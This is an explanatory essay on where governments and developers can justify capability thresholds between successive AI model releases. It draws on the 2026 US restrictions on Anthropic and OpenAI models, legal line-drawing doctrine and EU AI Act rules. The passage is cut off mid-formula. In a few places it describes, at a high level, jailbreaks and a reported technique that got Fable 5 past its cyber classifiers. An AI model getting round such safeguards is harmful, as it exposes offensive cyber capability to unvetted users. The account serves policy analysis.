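# Drawing a capability threshold between successive AI model releases: whether gradual progress can justify the line, and who decides where it falls

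## The 2026 restrictions and the question they raised

In AI governance, a capability threshold is a stated level of ability above which different rules apply to a model. The ability might be completing a network attack unaided or helping a novice make a weapon. A developer sells a model below the threshold like any other product, but may have to build stronger protections before releasing one above it or limit it to selected users, and a government may require a licence.

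Such levels are hard to set because AI models come in series, and each model is usually somewhat better than the last. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, sold Claude Opus 4.6, then 4.7, then 4.8. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two new Anthropic models, while the company's older models and its rivals' models stayed on sale. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back its newest model at the government's request. Critics asked why the line fell there and who had the right to draw it.

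### How a model line comes about

A model line is a developer's series of successive models, each building on or replacing the last. Developers start a new model with pre-training, in which a learning algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers (the model's weights) until the model predicts text well. Anthropic pre-trained Claude Mythos Preview, the model with which the 2026 events began, on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Further training, called post-training, then makes the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them.

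Developers save checkpoints of a model during training. Checkpoints of the same model can differ in ability. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version so its testers can see what the model can do without safeguards. Test results therefore depend on which version the testers used. Most results in the system card come from the final checkpoint with safeguards on, but Anthropic used the helpful-only version for parts of the risk assessment.

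Release means making one version of a model available to users outside the developer, whether to everyone or to selected partners. The model may have existed for some time before then. For example, Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview for internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the company published the system card.

Safeguards are measures that limit what users can get from a model. Developers build some into the model by training it to decline dangerous requests. Others are separate from the model, including the classifiers at the centre of the June 2026 dispute. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of the two models in the dispute, flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said this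 happens in under 5% of sessions.

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes let harmful ones through, and the developer has to choose which kind of mistake to tolerate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get past. Users sometimes get around the classifiers with a prompting technique called a jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Some narrow jailbreaks reach only into the safety margin, where requests carry little danger, and Anthropic maintains that nobody had found a more serious jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June. No universal jailbreak was known at launch, though the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards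 one in a short first round of tests. Anthropic thinks a fully jailbreak-proof model is probably impossible.

A compute threshold attaches a consequence to the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and a capability threshold attaches one to what the model can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a capability threshold for AI research, which a model crosses by compressing two years of progress into one. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, includes a "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. Both companies test new models against these levels and publish the results, so outsiders can at least see which level they applied. With the 2026 restrictions, outsiders mostly couldn't see which level had been applied.

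### From April to July 2026

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said in it that the model would not go on general sale. In tests, the model had autonomously found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave access only to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The software blogger Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, quoted the company's longer-term aim of offering models of this class to all its users once it had better safeguards, and thought the delay a reasonable trade-off.

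Anthropic noted in the system card that its decision to withhold the model did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it still rated the risk of catastrophe as low. It withheld the model because it judged the increase in cyber ability to be larger than at most earlier releases. So the first line of the year rested on a developer's judgement about a single release rather than on a written threshold.

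The general release came on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for showing new models to the government early. Anthropic launched one underlying model as two products: Fable 5, which had the new classifiers and went to everyone, and Mythos 5, which had the cyber safeguards lifted and went to the Glasswing partners. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks", but that its safeguards were now strong enough for a general release.

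Three days later, on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21pm Eastern Time according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses under US export law to tell a specific company about a new licence requirement. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States.

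The order would have let American users keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. All its other models stayed available.

Negotiations followed, and on 26 June Lutnick partly relented. In a second letter, quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, he wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place for "certain trusted partners". The licence requirement for Mythos 5 no longer applied to a list of named entities and their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. The government had a list of who would be using it, and could have no such list for a product open to the public.

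Lutnick withdrew the rest of the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. The model returned with a new classifier that, by the company's figures, blocks the technique behind the dispute in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic had also promised to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

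On 26 June, the day of the partial easing, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes, the strongest called Sol, and limited all three to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for the limit, and that the company did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. The article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of approved organisations at around 20. The Next Web (2026) described the preview as the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

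The restriction on GPT-5.6 was brief. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The clearance allowed a general release in July.

### What is on the record

The Commerce Department did not publish the 12 June letter when it sent it, and over the first weekend outsiders knew its contents mainly from Anthropic. Reuters reporters saw a copy on Monday 15 June. Bloomberg published the text the next day, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a legal essay on the order in Harvard Law Review. Commentary from those first days therefore describes several details as unknown that were public by the middle of the week.

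Reporters who had the text of the letter described Lutnick's reasons differently. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, says he acted because officials feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times, says he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. These accounts can both be accurate, because Lutnick named a type of risk for which the law he cited allows controls but gave no facts to show that these two models posed it. The Harvard Law Review essay also notes that the regulation he cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the order covered every foreign national.

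The government's best on-record statement came a month later, in July, when Jeffrey Kessler answered questions at a House committee hearing reported by S&P Global (2026). Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. For the technical assessment, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another body within the department. He confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said the law did not require one. The government still had not explained what the evaluation found or what level of ability would have been low enough to escape the order.

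The government's request about GPT-5.6 is well documented because OpenAI announced it, but the reason for it is second-hand. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an Axios passage in which an unnamed source said the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The same source said officials wanted to be sure that any model of that calibre had adequate safeguards. The claim that the government approved access customer by customer also comes from press reports, which describe what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told his staff.

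OpenAI's own test results only partly clarify what "Mythos-like" means. On ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much output. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself, and OpenAI concluded that it fell short of the Critical level in the company's framework. The blogger doubted that Sol was comparable to Mythos, arguing that being able to reproduce a particular finding is different from being able to do what only Mythos can do. Because no capability level had been published, there was no way to settle whether Sol was "Mythos-like".

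### Why the government acted on 12 June

A reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards is the best-supported explanation. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to help find software flaws, a use its classifiers were meant to block. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the warning to officials, according to Reddie. The Wall Street Journal published a similar report, which Kessler would neither confirm nor deny. Anthropic said that the government had described the problem to it only verbally. The Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026) also attributes the order to fears that somebody could get around the model's guardrails. The controls ended once Anthropic had trained a classifier against the technique and the government had reviewed the result, which also fits this explanation.

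It is less clear how serious the weakness was. Anthropic called it narrow and said that older models, including its competitors', could do the same things. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. CAISI's view would carry more weight than either, since Kessler named it as the body that does the government's assessments. According to Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a favorable assessment, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, it is hard to see why the matter was urgent enough for an order on a Friday evening.

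The reported weakness is compatible with the danger Lutnick named in his letter. Anthropic had reserved the model's full cyber abilities for partners it had vetted, and a serious enough flaw in Fable 5's safeguards would have opened them to anyone with an account, including a foreign intelligence service. Officials could have learned of the flaw from Amazon and then cited diversion as the legal ground.

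Some reporting pointed instead to a group with links to China that had supposedly already gained access to Mythos. Officials reportedly worried that an adversary could copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a practice known as distillation. This account goes well beyond Lutnick's letter, which discussed what foreign users might do, and the support for it is thin. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that it rests on a single source and that Anthropic says nobody in government ever raised the matter with it. The account also fits poorly with the remedy, since blocking the technique that Amazon had reported would do little about a group that already had access.

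Others suspected that the government was acting on a grudge. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government had then put the company on a national security blacklist, and the two sides were still in court over it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, discusses the June order in the context of this dispute and of what it calls a long history of using federal power against the president's enemies. It also concedes that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. The evidence for a grudge is circumstantial because it shows a motive but does not connect it to the decision.

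The treatment of OpenAI is evidence against the idea that hostility toward Anthropic prompted the order. OpenAI was on far better terms with the administration and had signed its own contract with the Defense Department for classified work, yet it still had to hold back GPT-5.6. The blogger who quoted Axios's source took this as a sign that officials were not mainly out to hurt Anthropic. But Anthropic was treated more harshly, receiving an order after launch with a threat of criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request before launch. According to a person close to Anthropic who spoke to Reuters, the government had also tested and approved Anthropic's model before it launched. Timing explains part of the difference, because officials can ask a company to delay an unreleased model, but one already on sale has to be recalled. Hostility may have made the order harsher than necessary without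 having prompted it.

### Two separate questions

People arguing over these events often treated two questions as one, though each needs its own answer. The first is whether a line at a single release can be justified when the models on either side may differ only by degree. The second is who may draw such a line, and by what procedure.

People can agree that a threshold is justified and still disagree about who should set it and how. Anthropic drew its own line in April, when it kept Mythos Preview from the public, and in its statement of 12 June it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected that Commerce had acted on weak evidence and outside any statutory process. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a power to restrict models temporarily, subject to court review, and objects that the administration took such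 a power without asking Congress. Even a legislature with clear authority to set a threshold could put it between two equally capable models. If Anthropic is right that older models could do what alarmed officials in June, the line was in the wrong place regardless of who drew it. Otherwise, the line may have been reasonable, and the problem may have been how Commerce set it.

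## Does gradual improvement make every line arbitrary?

The case against ever drawing a line at a single release starts from the way model lines develop. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each release is only slightly better than the last.
2. A slight difference in ability cannot justify a large difference in treatment.
3. So no release can be the right place for a line.

Gradual improvement can make any line seem arbitrary. If a government let Anthropic sell Opus 4.7 freely but required a licence for Opus 4.8, it would have trouble explaining why.

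### The heap paradox

Ancient writers credited Eubulides of Miletus, a Greek logician of the fourth century BC, with a puzzle about a heap of sand. One grain is not a heap. Adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. It seems to follow that no number of grains makes a heap, which is absurd. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for heap. Nearly all of them think one of the steps must be wrong, but they still disagree about which.

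The argument about releases has the same form. In a series of releases numbered 1 to 20, let T(k) be the treatment of release k, either "open sale" or "restricted". Together the premises imply that T(k) = T(k+1) for every pair of neighbours, so T(1) = T(20). Suppose release 1 can write a passable paragraph and release 20 can shut down a national power grid for any customer who asks. If release 1 belongs on open sale, the argument implies that release 20 does too.

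The argument works just as well backwards. Nearly everyone would restrict release 20. Release 19 is only slightly weaker, so officials must restrict that too, then release 18, and so on down to the model that writes passable paragraphs. The same premises therefore imply both that officials may not start restricting models at any point in the series and that they may not leave any model unrestricted. Anyone who thinks that release 1 should be on sale and release 20 should not has to accept a change of treatment between some pair of successive releases, and the remaining question is which pair.

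Gradual improvement cannot justify exempting every model from restrictions, because it is an equally good argument for restricting every model. A critic can still consistently hold that no model should ever face restrictions, but that position needs a different justification.

Premise 2 is the weak point, though people find it plausible because one version of it is true. A small difference between two neighbouring models is not, by itself, a good reason to treat them very differently. But the argument needs the stronger claim that there can be no other reason, and that claim is false because models far apart in the series differ a great deal and the rule has to change somewhere between them.

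Small steps can mislead people in practice as well as in logic. In *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Eugene Volokh retells a parable popular with libertarians, in which people resist an outright attack on their rights but let the same rights erode slowly. Officials who compare each new model only with its predecessor could make a similar mistake, approving twenty small steps without anyone considering the very large change they add up to.

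### Three claims that critics run together

A critic who calls a line arbitrary may mean that capability did not jump at the release where the line was drawn, that no exact point is uniquely correct, or that no line is justified. The first two claims do not establish the third.

Suppose regulators could score every model's ability to attack computer networks from 0 to 100, and knew that the harm from open sale begins to outweigh the benefit at exactly 50. The only correct line would be 50, even if scores rose by one point per release, so a correct line can exist without a jump in scores. A jump does not guarantee one either. If one model scores 40 and the next scores 70, lines at 45, 55 and 65 all sort the two models the same way, and the choice among them hardly matters.

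A critic who argues that no line is justified because no exact point is uniquely correct must assume that a legitimate line can have only one right position. Hardly anyone believes this about other rules. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, concede that there is something inherently arbitrary about a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66, but point out that most characteristics vary continuously and governments set limits anyway. A motorist can believe that 64 or 66 would work equally well and still think there should be a limit.

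A jump in capability does not by itself justify a line either. A model might be much better than its predecessor at translating poetry, and nobody would want to restrict it for that. Testers can find out whether a particular release jumped, and their results can help officials decide where to place a line, but they cannot show whether officials may draw one at all.

The scoring example also shows that a regulator can get most of the benefit from a line that is only roughly right. Suppose the net harm from selling a model openly is one unit at a score of 51, two units at 52, and so on, and that models are spread evenly along the scale. Putting the line at 52 instead of 50 allows the sale of models with a net harm of up to two units, while putting it at 60 allows models with a net harm of up to ten. The total loss is half the square of the error, so it is 2 units with the line at 52 and 50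 units with the line at 60.

This holds only where harm rises steadily. If a model becomes much more dangerous once it can complete an attack unaided, a line slightly on the wrong side of that point could have serious consequences.

### Replies from the law

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Irwin v. Gavit* (1925), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes addressed an argument that similar cases should be treated alike. A relative's will gave Gavit quarterly payments from the income of a trust fund. Federal law taxed income but exempted bequests. Gavit's lawyer argued that if the will had left him $150,000 in fifteen yearly instalments, everyone would have called it a bequest, and that the actual payments were no different from Gavit's point of view.

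Holmes was not troubled by the question of where to draw the line, which he called "the question in pretty much everything worth arguing in the law". He added that day and night are only types. He found it easy enough to tell a gift paid out of a fund's income from a gift of capital paid in instalments, so he could hold that Gavit owed the tax without saying exactly where income ends and bequests begin. An official can likewise be confident that a model like Mythos Preview is well past any sensible line for cyber ability without knowing which weaker model would have been the first to cross it.

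Holmes gave a fuller account three years later, in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louisville Gas & Electric Company v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky taxed the recording of mortgages at 20 cents per $100, but exempted mortgages that fell due within five years. The majority struck the tax down because equal protection requires the same rule for people in similar circumstances. Holmes replied that any such line looks arbitrary to someone who ignores the need for it, since it could be drawn nearly as well a little to one side. He argued that because a line is necessary and no logical method can fix it exactly, judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

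Holmes thought a line still had to be justified, even when one had to be drawn somewhere. He first explained why Kentucky might want to treat long and short mortgages differently. Long ones tended to secure large loans in the money market, while short ones tended to secure small loans to needy borrowers. He then defended five years as a reasonable place to separate them. Someone defending a line between AI models likewise has to show that models well above it pose a danger that models well below it do not, and then that the line falls within a reasonable range. On The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh describes such a range as a zone of possible decisions, where most observers won't much complain wherever a judge draws the line.

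Critics of the June order also complained that comparable models stayed on sale. A line can be justified despite some inconsistency of this kind. In *Dominion Hotel, Inc. v. Arizona* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a legislature to deal with an evil where it seemed worst and leave out some similar cases, when a mathematically exact rule would have done the public more harm than good. But the legislature still needed a reasonable ground for the distinction. If older models really were just as dangerous, the June order lacked that ground, and the complaint did not depend on gradual improvement.

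In *Vagueness in Law* (2000), the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott applies the heap paradox to a British statute that lets police shut down a "rave", which it defines partly by whether loud music at night is likely to cause serious distress. He imagines a million organisers tried one after another, each of whom played the music imperceptibly more quietly than the one before, from deafening to almost silent. Every defendant can ask why the court should convict him if it is going to acquit the next. The statute contains no answer, but the court still has to start acquitting somewhere. In Endicott's view, such vagueness is an unavoidable part of law, and judges can respect the rule of law while deciding cases to which the law gives no single right answer.

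Endicott also raises a difficulty for ranking models from weakest to strongest. Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, quote his comparison of a thousand people scattered across Hyde Park with six angry people shouting outside a government building. Either group might count as a borderline crowd. Adding a seventh person makes the angry group more of a crowd, but nobody can say how it now ranks against the people in the park, because numbers and density do not combine into one scale.

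AI models can be hard to rank for the same reason. GPT-5.6 Sol kept up with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, but did not complete an attack on real browsers. Whether Sol is "slightly weaker" than Mythos Preview depends on which of these abilities matters more. Premise 1 depends on a single scale of capability, and so does any defense of a line as the point where models become "too capable" in general.

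Officials need to know what the line is for before they can choose what to measure. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) asks the reader to picture a hundred women standing in order of height and to mark where "tall" begins. Nobody can do this sensibly without knowing whether "tall" means able to reach a closet shelf or able to play professional basketball. Kolber, a law professor, uses "drawing a line in the dark" to mean having to choose a cutoff without knowing its purpose or its consequences. Jurors do this when they have to separate murder from manslaughter by how reckless the defendant was, without being told what sentence follows.

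Where to draw a line between AI models also depends on what happens when a model crosses it. Officials can set the threshold low if the developer only has to publish more test results, because a mistake does little harm, but they need a stronger reason for their choice if the developer must withdraw the product. The same model may therefore be above the threshold for one requirement and below the threshold for another.

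### Why fix a line in advance

Since no exact point is uniquely correct, a government might prefer to judge every release on its merits instead of fixing a line. The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the two approaches in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, officials decide what the law requires before people act. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, they settle the details afterwards in each case. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to use, because people have to guess how officials will apply them and officials have to work out the answer every time. If a rule costs R more to write and saves s each time somebody relies on it, it is worth writing if people will rely on it more than R/s times.

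Frontier AI companies release only a few models a year, and the models differ from one another, which favours a standard. But many customers build products on each model and need to know whether it will still be available next month, so a rule would spare them much guesswork. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic's customers found out what the government required only when Fable 5 stopped working. Kaplow's comparison depends more on how often officials will have to decide such cases, and how many people have to plan around the answer, than on whether capability rises smoothly.

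The economist Thomas Schelling described a way to choose among points that would all work. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he reported asking people how they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. The booth had no special merit, but people expected others to think of it. Schelling thought that such focal points also helped enemies limit a war. Both sides can understand "no gas" without discussing it, while "some gas" leaves open how much, what kind and in which circumstances.

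Competing developers and governments that do not trust each other are in a similar position. A round number or a famous model can make a good threshold for them because everyone already knows it. But being well known only helps to choose among points that are reasonable on other grounds, so a famous model that could do no harm would be a poor place for a line.

### Duties that rise by degrees

A government could give developers duties that increase with what their models can do, instead of drawing one line with a large effect. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, Kolber (2016) calls a law "smooth" if a gradual change in the conduct it covers produces a gradual change in its consequences, and he compares this to a dimmer switch. A law is "bumpy" if a small change in conduct sometimes has a dramatic effect and sometimes has none.

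Accident law has moved from a strict cutoff toward a graded rule. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, injured people who were even slightly at fault could lose all their compensation. Most American states now reduce compensation in proportion to the injured person's share of the fault, though many still deny it above a certain share.

With a smooth rule, a slightly misplaced line does only slight damage. Kolber gives an example in which a small difference had a large effect. A man named Smith offered to trade an automatic weapon for cocaine, and the Supreme Court decided that this counted as "using" a firearm in a drug crime, which carried a minimum sentence of thirty years. If the Court had read "using" a little more narrowly, Smith would have faced a far lighter sentence for the drug deal alone.

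The earlier calculation about misplaced lines compared only open sale and restriction. At a score of 50, society is indifferent between those two options, but it may prefer a third, such as open sale with strict filters. A single cutoff excludes the third option, so even a perfectly placed cutoff can be the wrong policy for models near it.

For AI models, the lowest tier might require developers to publish test results. Higher tiers might add government testing before release, then filters that block dangerous requests, and the top tier might also limit access to customers the developer has checked. Parts of this already existed in 2026, when Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone but kept Mythos 5 for selected partners. Arnold and Bernardo recommend tiered requirements and different definitions of the covered models for different duties. They also suggest exemptions that would let a developer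 drop some duties after a model had been in use for months without materially adding to the risk in question.

Graduated duties work best when the response can be scaled, officials are unsure where danger begins, and testers can at least place a model in the right tier. Graduated duties also give developers less reason to stop just short of a line. Under a single cutoff of 50, a developer whose model would score 51 can avoid every duty by holding it to 49, perhaps without making it noticeably safer.

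Some responses to gradual improvement are all-or-nothing. A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, and it cannot usefully half-publish them. If copies of a model would let anyone carry out a catastrophic attack, officials need a yes-or-no answer before the weights are published.

A single cutoff may also be worth having because people can apply it quickly. Kolber accepts that police officers need a simple rule for when they can arrest someone without a warrant, and that the line between felonies and misdemeanours gives them one, even though it only loosely matches the seriousness of crimes. A tiered system with five equal steps reduces the stakes at each step to a fifth, but it also creates five places where a developer can argue that its model belongs on the other side.

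Katz and Sandroni doubt that lawmakers can use a sliding scale in many cases, because lawmakers cannot rank the possibilities in the middle. They imagine a committee that interviews a hundred candidates for about six jobs. The members agree on hiring three and rejecting ninety, but disagree about the other seven. Hiring three or ten is easy to defend. To hire six, the committee would have to rank the disputed candidates, and every plausible method gives a different order.

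This is a serious problem for a scheme that gives each model one overall grade, but it matters less if each duty depends on one ability. A regulator could require cyber filters because of what a model can do to computer networks, and biology filters because of its ability to help someone make a pathogen, without deciding which of two models is more capable overall. Some ranking problems would remain within each field, as the comparison of Sol with Mythos Preview shows.

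### The GPT-4 line of 2023

The best-known attempt to use a named release as a line is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable by outsiders, and they called on governments to impose one if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

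OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signatories argued that current systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. They also quoted OpenAI's view that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and wrote that this point had arrived. Their case did not depend on a sharp difference between GPT-4 and a slightly stronger model. GPT-4 was the strongest publicly available model and the most discussed, which made it a focal point in Schelling's sense. Because the pause covered only stronger systems, no company would have had to withdraw a product.

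Many of the critics objected to the pause itself. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called it a terrible idea and saw no realistic way to carry it out without government intervention, which he also opposed. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on an earlier paper about the dangers of language models thought the letter distracted from harm that companies were already doing by focusing on hypothetical dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt.

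Sam Altman criticised the line more directly, saying at an event in April 2023 that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He had a point, because the signatories had not defined "more powerful". If they meant training computation, other labs could not compare their models with GPT-4, because OpenAI had kept its figure secret. If they meant what a model can do, a lab would find out for certain only after the training that the signatories wanted to stop.

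No leading lab announced a pause. In May 2023, within the six months, Google said it was training a new model called Gemini, and in December it presented the largest version as better than GPT-4 on most standard tests. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, the same year. Policymakers who later wanted a line near the frontier based it on the amount of computation used in training instead of a named model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set the line at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25. Outside estimates put GPT-4 between the two, at about 2 × 10^25.

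The GPT-4 line failed because the signatories had no agreed way to tell which systems were above it and no power to make anyone stop, not because improvement was gradual. In June 2026, an unnamed source called GPT-5.6 "Mythos-like", again using a named release as the measure, though this time the developer did what the government wanted.

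## Deciding what counts as a new model

A restriction on one release is only useful if officials can tell which model it covers. If a government restricts a model by name and the developer then trains it for another week, connects it to a web browser or sells it under a different name, somebody has to decide whether the restriction still applies. Developers who are not trying to evade a restriction face a similar question whenever they improve a model they have already tested, because they need to know whether the old results still hold.

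### Why version names are a poor guide

Developers choose version names, and no rule required Anthropic to call one upgrade 4.8 rather than 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two names for one underlying model, and customers using Fable 5 sometimes got answers from Opus 4.8.

A model's abilities can also change while its name stays the same. Further training changes its weights. Tools, such as a browser or a program for running code, let it do more with the same weights. Running for longer can let it try more approaches to a problem before it answers. Changes to its safeguards affect what users can get from it.

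Most of these changes do not alter the model itself, at least as engineers see it. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) count fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as a change to the model. They do not count better prompts or added tools, though they accept that these can improve results on some tasks. If a model can complete a network attack only after somebody gives it tools, a capability threshold based only on the weights will miss the point at which the model became dangerous.

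### The European rule on a model's lifecycle

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. To apply the Act, officials need to know where one model stops and another starts. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. Anything the developer later does to that model, before or after putting it on sale, belongs to the same lifecycle. The Commission chose this reading because developers work in overlapping steps, such as merging two sets of weights, that leave no clear boundary.

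According to the comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the consultation draft left open the possibility that a developer's own modification could create a new model, but the final text removed it.

A developer gains nothing under this rule by renaming a model or calling an upgrade minor. It has to assess and reduce the model's risks for as long as the model exists, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. But the rule does not help a government draw a line between two releases. Version numbers do not show whether Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 came from the same pre-training run. EU law would treat them as one model if they did and as two if they did not, however much or little they differed.

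The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, partly fills this gap. Signatories must revise their report on a model when its abilities change materially, whether through further training, new tools or more computation at the time of use. If they make the change deliberately, they must finish the new risk assessment before customers get the upgrade. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

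Under the code, a developer can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one whose risks it has already found acceptable. For example, it can skip outside evaluation. To qualify, the newer model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant tests and have no known difference that could foreseeably increase the risk.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Companies and officials will therefore probably settle many doubtful cases in private, and other developers may learn little from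 them.

### When another company changes the model

Different rules apply when one company modifies another's model, for instance by fine-tuning one whose weights are public. The European Commission treats the second company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25.

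The Commission uses a fraction because training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data. A model ten times larger takes ten times as many operations to train on the same extra data, so a fixed number would catch modest changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones. California's legislature nevertheless chose a fixed number in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have produced a new covered model.

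If a company cannot know or estimate how much compute went into the original model, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Most companies that meet the one-third threshold only have to document their own modification. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company takes on the full duties for such models. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the threshold for now. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary, criticises the lack of detail about what makes a change "significant" and advises companies to consider the question carefully themselves.

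The AI Act has another test for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A change to such a system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that this test does not carry over to general-purpose systems because they usually have no original assessment for a defined purpose to compare a change with. One of his examples is a chat system that can act much more autonomously after its provider adds tools and planning.

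Schnurr also notes that providers of high-risk systems can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A similar test for frontier models would give developers a reason to describe future upgrades broadly at the start, so that hardly any later change counted as unplanned.

### Measuring how far a model has changed

Officials care whether the model behaves differently, and compute is a stand-in for that. They could instead test the old and new versions and compare the results. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

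One is to score both versions on several broad abilities and add up the differences. If the original scores 5 on each of four abilities and the new version scores 6, 5, 7 and 5, the distance between them is 1 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 3. In general,

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|,

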